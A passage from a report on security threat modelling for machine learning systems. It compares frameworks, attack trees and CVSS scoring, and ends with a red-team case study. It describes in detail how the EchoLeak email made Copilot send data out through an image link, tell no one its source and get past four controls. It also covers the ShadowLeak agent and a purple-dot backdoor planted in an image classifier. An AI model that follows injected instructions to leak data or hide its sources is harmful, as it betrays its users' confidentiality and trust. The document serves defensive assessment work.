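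The unit of division is an asset. Mauri and Damiani have six categories of asset (data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts), and they concentrate on data. They get from an asset to a threat through failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that engineers first used in the military and then in aerospace. It has four steps, shown here for the bank's fraud labels:

1. List what the asset is supposed to do. The labels tell the training job which old payments were fraudulent.
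2. List what each function depends on, including the functions of other assets. Investigators can only label a payment correctly if the database shows them the right record.
3. Identify defects that would stop the asset from doing its job, with their causes and effects. These are the failure modes. Somebody could delete labelled payments, add false ones or change enough labels to shift the model's decision boundary.
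4. Map each failure mode to the property it violates, and so to a STRIDE threat. Changed labels violate integrity, so the threat is tampering.

The second step is the most useful for assessing a whole system, because the assessor must state something close to an interface assumption. In the fraud example, an assessor who listed what the blocking rule depends on would have to write down that scores arrive within 200 milliseconds.

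Examining failures one asset at a time also reveals weaknesses that a more general list could omit. Developers often stop training when the model's error on a validation set starts to rise, since that suggests the model is memorising its training data. Mauri and Damiani warn that altering a single validation record could cause a false rise and end training too early. Listing validation data separately prompts an assessor to consider who can edit it.

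### STRIDE-AI on an energy project

Mauri and Damiani applied the method to TOREADOR, an EU-funded project in which Light-source, a renewable energy provider, used machine learning to predict equipment failures and manage power flows. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger, which forwards them to the company's own systems. Software on those systems prepares the data and passes it to the TOREADOR platform, which trains the model and returns predictions. Staff view the predictions on a dashboard and decide which equipment needs maintenance.

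The researchers identified nine data and model assets and analysed the stream of training data in detail. Labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats to it are spoofing and tampering. An attacker could spoof by impersonating the model to the company's platform, or the platform to the model. They could tamper by adding false readings or changing the labels on real ones.

The data loggers sign their readings, so the assessor can rule out false readings from elsewhere. But the signatures don't protect the labels, because the company's platform adds those afterwards. Someone who tested only the loggers would find that the signatures work, and could wrongly conclude that nobody can alter the training data, which includes the labels.

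Mauri and Damiani then scored both threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10. Spoofing scored 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, for an average of 4.0. Tampering scored 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, for an average of 4.4. Both count as medium risks. They acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. Here, raising the damage score for spoofing by two points would produce a tie.

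The mapping from assets to properties also leaves room for judgement. The general table lists authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorisation for raw data, but not integrity. Yet the attacks it includes for raw data include secret modification, and in the energy project the researchers assign integrity to the raw data streams. An assessor who followed the general table strictly would leave tampering off the list for the bank's payment records.

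The energy project shows that people can apply the method to a real design. It doesn't show how well the method finds threats, because the researchers didn't attack the system or compare their results with those of another team. They also excluded the choice of security controls from the method.

### One diagram for conventional and machine learning threats

Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, criticise STRIDE-AI for using a non-standard diagram and for not making clear how the threats follow from it. They also think failure mode and effects analysis is complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering. Their 2025 study returns to ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts draw a data-flow diagram and consider a fixed set of threats for each kind of element:

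| Element | Example at the bank | STRIDE threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A shop | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | A score on its way to the blocking rule | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | The model registry | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | The feature job | All six |

With this approach, the way analysts draw a component can remove a threat from the assessment. Jaal and Bahsi found an earlier study of a mobile health system in which the analysts drew the model as an external entity. Tampering and information disclosure don't apply to external entities, so nothing prompted the analysts to consider whether someone could replace or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi draw the model registry as a data store, to which both threats apply.

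Their own example is a design for a healthcare system in which patients wear sensors for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A phone app sends the readings to a medical institution, where a model helps staff make decisions. The diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Four processes, one data store and nine data flows belong to the machine learning part, and the study covers only those in detail.

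Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats there. Ten are conventional, such as intercepting patient data, and eight are specific to machine learning, such as poisoning. Ten of the 18 affect data flows, five affect processes and three affect the data store. This supports Shostack's point about flows, since an analysis of components alone would have had no direct entry for more than half of these threats. However, the proportion comes from one diagram and would change if that diagram were drawn in more or less detail.

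A diagram with both kinds of threat also shows how one can enable the other. An attacker who changes a query on its way to the model can cause evasion. An attacker who only reads queries and answers commits a conventional breach of confidentiality, but can also use the data to build a copy of the model and plan evasion with it. At the bank, an intruder who could read traffic to and from the inference server could collect scores without sending any payments, so a limit on the number of queries would not stop the intruder.

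The analysts also have to decide where to put the security boundaries. Jaal and Bahsi draw six, and they look for threats only to elements that interact with something across a boundary. They leave out the flow of the trained model from the training process to the tuning process because it stays inside one boundary, where they assume the organisation's procedures protect it. If the bank drew a single boundary around its training cluster and registry, the same rule would leave out the threat of someone swapping the model file as it moves between them.

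Jaal and Bahsi asked four experts from their professional networks to review the results. The experts agreed that the threats were relevant and the design choices made sense. Between them, they also suggested adding insider threats, privilege escalation, human error, physical attacks and backdoors. The researchers replied that these aren't specific to machine learning, but accepted that the first two deserve another look and that backdoors could affect model development. The review therefore gives some support for the threats on the list, but less for the list's completeness. The researchers note that there is no reference list of all the real threats to check it against.

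### Four layers and their test cases

Google's *SAIF risk map components* belongs to the company's Secure AI Framework, or SAIF. Google divides AI development into four areas and places 12 components in them:

- Data contains the data sources, the filtering and processing of data, and the training data that results.
- Infrastructure contains model frameworks and code, training and evaluation, storage for data and models, and the systems that serve the model.
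- Model contains the model itself and the software that filters its inputs and outputs.
- Application contains the product that uses the model and any agent or plugin it calls on.

Google's map links risks to these parts and suggests controls. Google separates data and models from conventional software because learned weights do some of the work that code used to do, so an attack on the weights can be as damaging as an attack on code. Google also warns that each plugin can bring in the risks of the other systems it uses.

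Google's use of "infrastructure" covers much more than the infrastructure layer in the three-layer split. In NVIDIA's framework, training is a pipeline step and a training library is a technology, but Google counts both as infrastructure. If two assessors use different frameworks and each report five infrastructure findings at the bank, they may have examined different things.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* gets from a layer to a threat by a shorter route, since it has a ready-made test for each threat. The guide follows Google's division closely, as Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* notes, and reached version 1.0 in November 2025. It contains 32 tests:

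| Layer | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, model extraction, hallucinations |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, membership inference |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, model theft during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, dataset diversity, data minimisation and consent |

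A test isn't always in the layer where a newcomer would look for it. Poisoned training sets come under the model layer, and poisoning during fine-tuning comes under infrastructure. None of the five data tests is specifically for poisoning. If the bank gave its data engineers only the data tests, they could pass all five without checking whether a gang had influenced the training records.

The guide covers more than security, with tests for toxic output and for people relying too heavily on AI. Several application tests are designed for language models, so they don't apply to the bank's fraud model. The fraud model does need the tests for model extraction, evasion, poisoning and resource exhaustion, which are spread over three layers.

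The guide assigns every test to one layer, though some tests will involve several parts of the system in practice. A realistic test for indirect prompt injection, for example, has to include the step that retrieves the attacker's document. But the guide has no fifth group for failures that happen even when parts from different layers each work as intended.

### Seven layers for agents: MAESTRO

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. Ken Huang introduced it in a Cloud Security Alliance article in 2025, arguing that older methods such as STRIDE don't deal adequately with agents that act on their own and interact with one another. It has seven layers:

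1. Foundation models, which are the models an agent relies on.
2. Data operations, including storage, processing and the retrieval of documents.
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents and connecting them to tools.
4. Deployment and infrastructure.
5. Evaluation and observability, which cover testing and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which runs through all the other layers.
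7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and other agents.

An assessor assigns a system's parts to layers, reviews the threats for each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. Huang names five kinds. In a supply-chain attack, a compromised part such as a software library affects other layers. In lateral movement, an attacker uses access to one layer to get into another. Privilege escalation means gaining extra rights in one layer and using them in others. Data leakage means one layer exposes another's data. In a goal misalignment cascade, one agent acquires a wrong goal, perhaps through poisoned data, and passes it on to other agents.

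Suppose a bank's model can issue refunds and receives a letter containing a hidden instruction. The instruction enters through data operations, the foundation model follows it, the agent framework calls the refund tool, and the money leaves through a business application in the ecosystem. An assessor who only listed threats by layer might record the prompt injection and the overly powerful tool as separate findings. The cross-layer step prompts the assessor to connect them.

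The Berryville analysis lists system-wide risks separately, whereas MAESTRO has assessors look for connections between layers as part of its procedure. The search still depends on the assessor's skill, because seven layers make 21 pairs and MAESTRO doesn't show which to examine first. Its five categories describe kinds of crossing between layers, but not what a connection would look like in a particular system.

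### The bank's service in all four frameworks

The bank's fraud service has no agent, so some of the MAESTRO placements are approximate. The other columns also involve some interpretation, because none of the frameworks covers this service.

| Part of the service | Berryville component | STRIDE-AI asset | Google and OWASP layer | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Raw data | Raw data | Data | Data operations |
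| Fraud labels | Raw data, then datasets | Labelled data | Data | Data operations |
| Feature job | Dataset assembly and inputs | Process | Data | Data operations |
| Training job | Learning algorithm | Process | Infrastructure | Foundation models |
| Evaluation step | Evaluation | Process, with test data as a separate asset | Infrastructure | Evaluation and observability |
| Model file | Model | Model | Model | Foundation models |
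| Model registry | None | Tool | Infrastructure | Deployment and infrastructure |
| Inference server | Inference algorithm | Tool | Infrastructure | Deployment and infrastructure |
| Score | Outputs | Inferences | Model | None |
| Blocking rule | None | No clear category | Application | Agent ecosystem, loosely |

The place of poisoning varies the most across the four schemes. It belongs to the datasets in the Berryville analysis, to data operations in MAESTRO, and to the model and infrastructure layers in OWASP's guide. In STRIDE-AI, its place depends on the attacker's method. An intruder who changes labels in the database is tampering with labelled data. But a gang that sends small, undisputed payments through its own shop is an authorised user of the payment system, and only changes and additions by *unauthorised* outsiders violate integrity as STRIDE-AI defines it. An assessor would more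 likely find this attack under raw data, where Mauri and Damiani discuss data owners who deliberately publish biased records.

OWASP's guide lists model theft twice, as extraction in the application layer and as theft during development in the infrastructure layer. Jaal and Bahsi likewise class extraction through queries as a machine learning threat and the theft of a model file as a conventional one. The bank loses the same model either way, but the separate entries are helpful because the two problems need different fixes, made by different people at the bank. Hiding exact scores from shops, for example, makes extraction harder but does not protect a file in an open bucket.

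The other divisions only partly capture the flood attack, which combined late scores with the blocking rule's fallback. An assessor could find the slow server through OWASP's test for resource exhaustion or the Berryville list's warning that attackers can easily control network delays. STRIDE-AI is less clear. Its definition of a model's availability requires useful outputs but doesn't mention a deadline, although Mauri and Damiani do expect a training library to finish its task on time.

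The fallback in the blocking rule is harder to find. The Berryville analysis has no component for it, and its output integrity risk concerns attackers who alter a result, which nobody does here. None of OWASP's 14 application tests specifically covers what a product does when the model fails to answer. MAESTRO has a step for cross-layer threats, but a late answer that makes another program let a theft through doesn't clearly fit any of the five kinds it lists.

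A data-flow diagram probably gives the assessor the best chance. It would show the flow of scores from the server to the rule, and denial of service is one of the three threats to consider for any flow. The assessor would then naturally ask what the rule does when the scores stop. STRIDE-AI's list of dependencies could lead to the same question if the assessor treated the rule as an asset. In both cases, the useful step is to examine what one part needs from another.

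No published study appears to apply these four frameworks to the same machine learning system and compare how many threats each one finds. Jaal and Bahsi cite a 2023 comparison of threat-identification methods for electronic health records, but the systems in it don't use machine learning. The published totals can't replace such a study because the 78 Berryville risks apply to a generic system, Jaal and Bahsi's 18 threats apply to part of one healthcare design, and OWASP's 32 items are tests. A fair comparison would give the same system to several teams, assign each a framework, and record how many threats each team listed, how many of those were real, and how many real threats it missed.

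## A healthcare assistant and an office assistant: joining component threats into attack paths

A list of threats for each component shows where an attacker could start, but an attacker usually needs several weaknesses to do serious harm. An attack tree is a diagram of how weaknesses combine. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each level below shows what the attacker needs to reach the level above. The attacker needs only one of the branches at an OR node, but all of them at an AND node.

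For the bank's fraud service, the goal at the top of the tree could be to get a stolen-card payment through. Below it is an OR node with two branches: the model gives the payment a low score, or no score arrives in time. The second branch is an AND node, because the attacker needs both a flood of traffic that slows the inference server and a blocking rule that allows payments without a score. The flood attack was hard to place in a list of components, but here it is one branch of the tree. However, drawing a tree doesn't reveal attack paths that nobody has thought of.

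### Generating paths automatically

An attack graph also shows how steps combine, and tools such as MulVAL can generate one from a description of a network. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) explain why MulVAL misses attacks on machine learning. It describes a host by its software, services, file permissions and network connections, so it treats a file of training data like any other file. If an intruder could edit the bank's fraud labels, MulVAL would show an altered file on one storage host, but not that next month's model would learn from the labels or that the blocking rule would then let thefts through.

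Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL to cover such consequences. Using Uber's and Google's production platforms as references, they identified 15 assets, from the central data store to performance monitoring, along with eight threats and 21 attack techniques. They recorded the access and knowledge each technique requires. Some evasion techniques require white-box knowledge, while others require only a general idea of the model's task and the ability to send queries and see the decisions.

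These requirements connect ordinary intrusions to attacks on models, so the theft of the bank's model file and the white-box evasion it enables belong on one path. Bitton and colleagues had security experts rank the attributes of attacks and turned the rankings into severity scores. The scores therefore reflect expert judgement, not how often attacks succeed.

### The healthcare assistant and its three goals

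Attack graphs depend on details such as network access rules and known vulnerabilities, which a team may not have until late in development. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, wanted a method that works on an early design, so they drew attack trees by hand. Their example is a language-model assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It has five main parts:

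- The web application receives users' questions.
- The healthcare platform holds electronic health records.
- The orchestrator plans tasks, calls tools and stores intermediate results.
- External resources include translation services and medical knowledge bases.
- The language model writes the guidance.

The researchers had already used STRIDE to list threats to each component and drawn eight trust boundaries. They sorted the threats into conventional attacks such as password theft, attacks on the model such as poisoning, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection. They then asked how an attacker could combine these threats to achieve three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to records and advice.

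Each goal has its own tree. An attacker could interfere with medical procedures in five main ways: injecting prompts, exploiting poorly managed sessions, manipulating the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and intercepting web traffic. The tree for leaked records has three main branches, and the tree for disruption has seven.

Most paths start with preconditions, which must already be met, and end with an execution step, the attack they make possible. For prompt injection, the precondition is control of the channel that carries prompts. An attacker can get this control through a stolen login, a compromised device, a stolen access key or intercepted traffic, or may already have it as a legitimate user. These five options form an OR node. The attacker then injects instructions directly or hides them in something the assistant consults, such as a translation or a knowledge base.

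Poisoning is an AND node. A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), lists three preconditions for it: access to the training data or pipeline, scheduled retraining, and weak data filtering. A hospital that never retrains its model would block this path even if its filters were poor.

The trees are called attack-defence trees because they also show controls, each attached to the step it makes harder. For instance, multi-factor authentication belongs next to the stolen login, and encryption next to intercepted traffic.

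### Scoring a path

The researchers score each step with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score combines impact, meaning how much damage a flaw can do, with exploitability, meaning how easy it is to use. The formula for exploitability is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on where the attacker must be, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on the privileges the attacker needs, and UI on whether a user has to act. The standard gives each possible value a fixed weight. An attack over a network with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user scores the maximum of 3.89. If the complexity is high, the score falls to 2.22.

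The assistant is only a design, so it has no recorded flaws to score. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore borrow scores from published flaws in other products that resemble each step. They combine them as follows:

- An OR node takes the highest score among its branches, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- An AND node takes the lowest, because the attacker has to get through the hardest.
- A path takes the lower of its precondition score and its execution score.
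- The execution step counts as highly complex unless most of the preconditions have low complexity.

The five ways to control the prompt channel score 2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07 and 2.22, and the precondition stage takes the highest score, 3.89. Prompt injection also scores 3.89, as does the whole path. The researchers add impact only at the top of the tree, because adding it at every step would count the same harm more than once. The impact here is 3.60, for serious damage to the integrity of medical advice. This brings the total to 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, a score CVSS classes as high.

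With no defences in place, 13 of the 15 main branches score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting web traffic under the first goal, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts under the third, at 6.5. Earlier researchers had found that CVSS hardly distinguishes between individual attacks on language models, and Nagaraja and Bahsi expected whole paths to differ more. They attribute the similar scores to their choice of serious, network-based attacks on an undefended system, and treat the scores mainly as a tool for ranking and comparison.

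Many of the attacks have the same CVSS score, so the scores do little to rank them until defences are added. The companion paper separates the attacks better by rating likelihood from 1 to 5. Prompt injection and model tampering both score 7.5 under CVSS, but the companion paper rates prompt injection 4 and tampering 2 or 3, because tampering requires access to the model's weights or training pipeline. A hospital deciding which to fix first would learn more from this simpler scale.

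### Comparing sets of defences

The framework represents a defence as a change to one of the four exploitability answers. For example, multi-factor authentication raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high, and requiring a person to approve risky actions adds user interaction. Logging and alerts leave the score unchanged because they don't make an individual attack harder to carry out, although they can limit the damage afterwards.

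Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of defences on two of the attack paths that lead to interference with medical procedures. They rate costs from 1, for a minor configuration change, to 4, for an organisation-wide programme.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Orchestrator errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Main preconditions only | 6.5 (cost 3) | 6.5 (cost 2–4) |
| All preconditions | 5.3 (cost 2–3) | 5.3 (cost 3–4) |
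| Execution step only | 5.9 (cost 1–3) | 5.3 (cost 2–4) |
| Preconditions and execution | 5.3 (cost 2–4) | 5.3 (cost 3–4) |

Protecting users' devices lowers the prompt injection score only to 6.5, because an attacker can steal a login instead. Securing all five entry points lowers it to 5.3. Guardrails on the prompts, such as separating instructions from data, lower it to 5.9 without changes to the surrounding platform.

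Once the preconditions are secured, adding human approval doesn't change the path score. The researchers consider this result useful because it can keep a team from paying for controls that don't reduce exploitability further, but they still see approval as a safeguard for high-impact actions. A doctor who reviews risky recommendations would probably catch some attacks that got past the other controls. The path score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the harder of the two stages.

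All the scores after defence are modelled. Nobody attacked the assistant with and without each control, so the fall from 7.5 to 5.3 depends on the researchers' judgement of which exploitability answers a control would change.

### Shared points

One of the study's main conclusions is that conventional, model and conversational attacks often pass through the same few points, such as authentication, the orchestrator's logic and the connections to outside tools. The trees support this, since weak authentication is a precondition in 10 of the 15 main branches and prompt injection appears under all three goals.

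Fixing a shared weakness doesn't necessarily close the attack paths that use it. The seven disruption branches share five preconditions at an OR node, including weak authentication and interfaces that accept unlimited requests, which both score 3.89. If the hospital fixed only the authentication, an attacker could use the interfaces instead, and all seven scores would stay the same.

A control has more effect at a step the attacker can't avoid. All five ways to control the prompt channel lead to the injection step, so a guardrail there applies whichever one the attacker uses. Assessors therefore need to check each shared step for other routes that avoid it.

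### Adding up three imperfect controls

Controls in sequence form an AND node from the attacker's side, because an attack has to get past every one of them. Suppose a company has three controls against malicious emails, and each misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the same emails defeat all three controls, the share is 10%, and the second and third controls add nothing. The results for 1,000 malicious emails show how much depends on the overlap:

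| How the failures overlap | Past the first | Past the second | Past the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Each later control misses half of what reaches it | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| The same emails defeat all three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In general, if the controls' individual miss rates are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

P(all controls miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

This holds because every attack that gets past all the controls must also get past the best one. For example, with miss rates of 20%, 10% and 2%, at most 2% of attacks get through. If the controls missed attacks independently of each other, 0.04% would get through, which is 50 times lower.

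Testing each component separately gives its miss rate but doesn't show how much the misses overlap. To measure the overlap, assessors have to run the same attacks through all the controls together, as researchers have done with layered malware detectors.

The miss rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. An attacker who finds one email that gets past all three controls can send copies of it to every employee. Each control then misses 100% of this attacker's emails, even if it misses only 10% of the emails in the test set. The upper bound still holds, but with the new miss rates it is 100%.

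### Why a path score is not a probability

The scoring rules for trees resemble this arithmetic. If the scores were probabilities, taking the lowest at an AND node would give the highest possible value, which assumes that the steps overlap completely. Taking the highest at an OR node would give the lowest possible value, because an attacker who can try five routes has at least as good a chance as with the best one alone. The AND rule would tend to overstate the risk and the OR rule to understate it, so the score for a large tree could be too high or too low.

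But a CVSS score isn't the probability that an attack works. A path with ten steps that each score 3.89 gets the same score as a path with one such step. If each step independently succeeded half the time, the one-step attack would work half the time and the ten-step attack about once in a thousand tries.

Securing all the preconditions for prompt injection lowers the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62, or by 58%, but this doesn't mean that 58% fewer attacks would succeed. The final score falls by a smaller percentage because the impact stays at 3.60, so even a defence that reduced exploitability to zero would leave a score of 3.6. Path scores can help a team compare designs, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many attacks to expect or to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

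### EchoLeak: four controls and one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches a user's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that could have let an outsider steal internal data by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

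The attack resembles NVIDIA's example of the malicious forum comment, with an email in place of the comment. When the employee asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email, and the model follows the instructions in it by putting confidential data into a web address in the answer. The employee's browser treats the address as the location of an image and loads it automatically, without a click.

Four controls stood in the way. The middle column of this table infers each control's assumption from the way it failed.

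| Control | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection | Malicious instructions look as if they are meant for an AI | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed external links and images from answers | The filter recognises every form of link that the chat window can display | The chat window displayed a form that the filter missed |
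| A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites | Approved sites don't pass requests on to other sites | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved site did |
| Answers named their sources | The model will name a source that influenced its answer | The email told the model not to mention it |

The controls also depended on one another. Copilot could safely combine outside emails with internal documents only if the classifier caught malicious emails or later controls kept the data from leaving. When the link filter failed, only the browser policy could stop the leak. That policy depended on the behaviour of a service belonging to another Microsoft product, and Copilot's developers may not have considered that service part of their system.

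The link filter had a component fault, because a test of its own specification should include every form of link that the chat window displays. The last step is closer to an emergent risk, because the browser policy and the Teams service together let the data out. The policy allowed an approved site, as intended, and the service fetched content from an address it received, which seems to have been its purpose.

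Although each control failed for a different reason, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied, because the researchers designed one attack to get past all of them. Their first version needed the user to click a link. They then switched to an image, which got through the same gap in the link filter, but the browser policy blocked it. One way around that policy required the user to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site, so they kept looking until they found another through the Teams service. Miss rates measured on a fixed set of emails would have been a poor guide to how the controls would perform against an attacker who could keep adjusting the same email.

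The attack still depended partly on chance, because Copilot had to retrieve the email. Ravia describes covering many workplace topics in one long email to make retrieval more likely. The demonstration worked for questions on various topics, but the account gives no overall success rate.

### Two severity scores and a probability

The entry for EchoLeak in GCVE (2025), an online vulnerability database, lists a CVSS score of 9.3 from Microsoft and one of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rated exploitability at 3.9 after rounding, but Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component's own security domain and included some loss of integrity. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that all damage stays within the assistant's domain, so their method would not capture Microsoft's judgement that it spread further.

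The healthcare framework gives the lower score to leaks of health records before any defences, so an attack on a product with four controls got the same exploitability score as an attack on a design with none. The controls may still have been useful, because the score describes only the attack that worked and leaves out any attempts they stopped.

GCVE also lists the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was 0.0717, or about 7%. This may be too high, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier on servers it controls. A flaw's severity and its probability of exploitation can differ a lot, so a team that treated the severity score of 9.3 out of 10 as a 93% chance of attack would greatly overestimate the probability.

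### The fix and the routes that remained

Aim's researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't need to install anything. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw against them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

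*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two reported changes to Copilot. One removes embedded images and the problematic type of link from incoming external content. The other lets organisations stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. The paper relies only on public information, so the full fix may include other changes.

The first change blocks a particular technique, while the second removes something the whole attack depends on. Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. These form an AND node, so removing any one breaks the path. Keeping outside emails away from Copilot removes the second condition, but staff can then no longer ask it to summarise messages from customers.

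The third condition is harder to remove because it is an OR node with several branches. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot put inbox data into a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and EchoLeak used automatic image loading instead.

Another attack, ShadowLeak, affected OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research when users connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the research agent sent the data from the service's side, so the request might not appear in the user's browser records. A browser policy like Copilot's would not have stopped it.

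In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed its defences against indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that a model reads). They include isolating untrusted text, detecting attacks and blocking known ways to send data out. The blocking is reliable only for routes that somebody has already found. Microsoft also advises developers to assume that injections are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. In the attack tree, this means assuming that the attacker will get past the classifier and relying on defences in the other branches of the AND node.

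### Whether the healthcare trees would have caught it

The healthcare trees include both indirect prompt injection and leaks of confidential records, so an assessor using them would have considered the right kinds of threat. But in these trees, the attacker must control the prompt channel before injecting anything. The EchoLeak attacker had no stolen login, compromised device or access key, and only had to send an email. Securing all five preconditions would lower the prompt-injection score to 5.3 without making an attack like EchoLeak any harder.

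Guardrails on the execution step are more relevant, but Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that they raise an attack's complexity from low to high. Copilot had a guardrail against injected prompts, but both official scores for EchoLeak still rate its complexity as low. The prompt-injection path also has no separate step for getting data out, and the link filter and the browser policy operated at that step.

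An assessor could correct these omissions in a tree for Copilot by adding outside email as a way in and an OR node for the ways out. The branch through Teams would still be easy to miss, since finding it requires knowing that a service on one of Copilot's approved sites will fetch an address outside that site. Aim's researchers learned this by examining the services on those sites.

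## Red-team assessments: a small image classifier and Microsoft's products

The scores in the healthcare trees are based on judgement, because nobody attacked the assistant. A red team attempts the attacks. The risk of an attack depends on its impact and likelihood, and Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* that threat modelling addresses the impact while red teaming helps to assess the likelihood. No team has time to test every threat on its list, so the result depends heavily on which threats it picks and how it tests them.

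### Husky AI and its threat model

Johann Rehberger, a red teamer who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built an image classifier called Husky AI in 2020 to attack it. It scores how likely a visitor's picture is to show a husky. According to Embrace The Red's *MLOps*, a gateway passes the uploaded picture to a small web server, which shrinks it to a fixed size, runs it through the model and sends back the score. The server loads the model from a file on its own disk, and at first it did not check whether anybody had changed that file.

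Rehberger drew the system in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which automatically proposed 96 threats. Many were repetitive, but he found the tool useful for pointing out problems he might not have considered. He then used STRIDE to review six assets, as Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* records:

| Asset | Example of a threat | His view of the defences |
|---|---|---|
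| Training, validation and test images | Someone alters stored images to spoil the training | Partial |
| Public web interface | Someone submits images until one wrongly scores as a husky | None |
| Stored model | Someone replaces the model file | Weak |
| Jupyter notebook used for development | Someone adds code that steals data | Strong enough |
| Key for the Bing service that supplied images | Someone steals the key | Partial, but the key has little value |
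| Remote login (SSH) and its keys | Someone steals an engineer's key | Sufficient, because passphrases protect the keys |

His published list has 19 threats, most with a note on how a red team could test the defence. For example, the system is supposed to verify the identity of the server it downloads images from, so the test checks whether the code does this. He ruled out one threat without a test. Visitors can't poison the model by uploading mislabelled pictures, because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads.

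Rehberger chose nine threats to attack because they were interesting from a machine learning point of view, but most of them start with files and tools rather than the model's input. Three involve giving the model misleading images. The other six are stealing the model file, replacing it, denying having replaced it, altering training images on disk, compromising a software library and planting code in the notebook.

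### Tests that reached the model

Rehberger started with boundary cases, as software testers often do. He sent the web interface an all-black image, an all-white image and images of random pixels. The black image got a low score, but the white one and many of the random ones scored as huskies. When he tried every solid shade from 0 to 255, between 30 and 40 also scored as huskies. This flaw was not apparent from the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, which was about 85%.

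He retrained the model with such images labelled as "not husky" and then tried 100,000 new random images. The highest score was about 30%, well below the 50% that counts as a husky. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* notes that he ran this retest directly on the model because the web interface was slower. He also proposed limiting how many requests a visitor could send, and a later post there lists that limit as in place. The retest provides evidence only about how the model handles random pixels, and didn't test the request limit, which an attacker using the public interface would encounter first.

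In another failed test, Rehberger made images that fooled well-known public models into seeing huskies, but they did not fool Husky AI. Although attacks often transfer between models, an assessor who tests an attack on a substitute model still has to try it on the real one.

He could also attack the resizing step. In an image-scaling attack, which Embrace The Red covers in the same series, the attacker hides a small picture inside a larger one so that it appears when software shrinks the larger image. A tester who gives the model images already in the right size skips the resizing code that makes this attack possible. The security company Trail of Bits has since described image-scaling attacks on production systems, including several of Google's Gemini products.

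### Tests that reached the software around it

The threat model listed the theft of login keys as mitigated because engineers protect their keys with passphrases. Rehberger demonstrated how to steal the model file without learning the passphrase. Engineers often run an SSH agent, a program that keeps unlocked keys in memory so that they don't have to type the passphrase each time. An intruder who has already taken over an engineer's laptop can use the agent to log in to the production server, then read and overwrite the model file. The passphrase only protects against a thief who needs to open the key file. Embrace The Red recommends temporary access rights that engineers request case by case.

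An attacker with write access can change what the model does. Rehberger trained a copy of the model to classify any image with a large purple dot in the lower right corner as a husky. His first attempt used a single training image with a white background, and the model also became more likely to label images with white backgrounds as huskies. He corrected this by adding a plain white image labelled "not husky". The altered model recognised the dot, but its accuracy on 1,316 test images fell to 71%. The bank could catch a drop that large by testing the model in production every day. An attacker who mixed the marked images into the full training data might cause a smaller drop.

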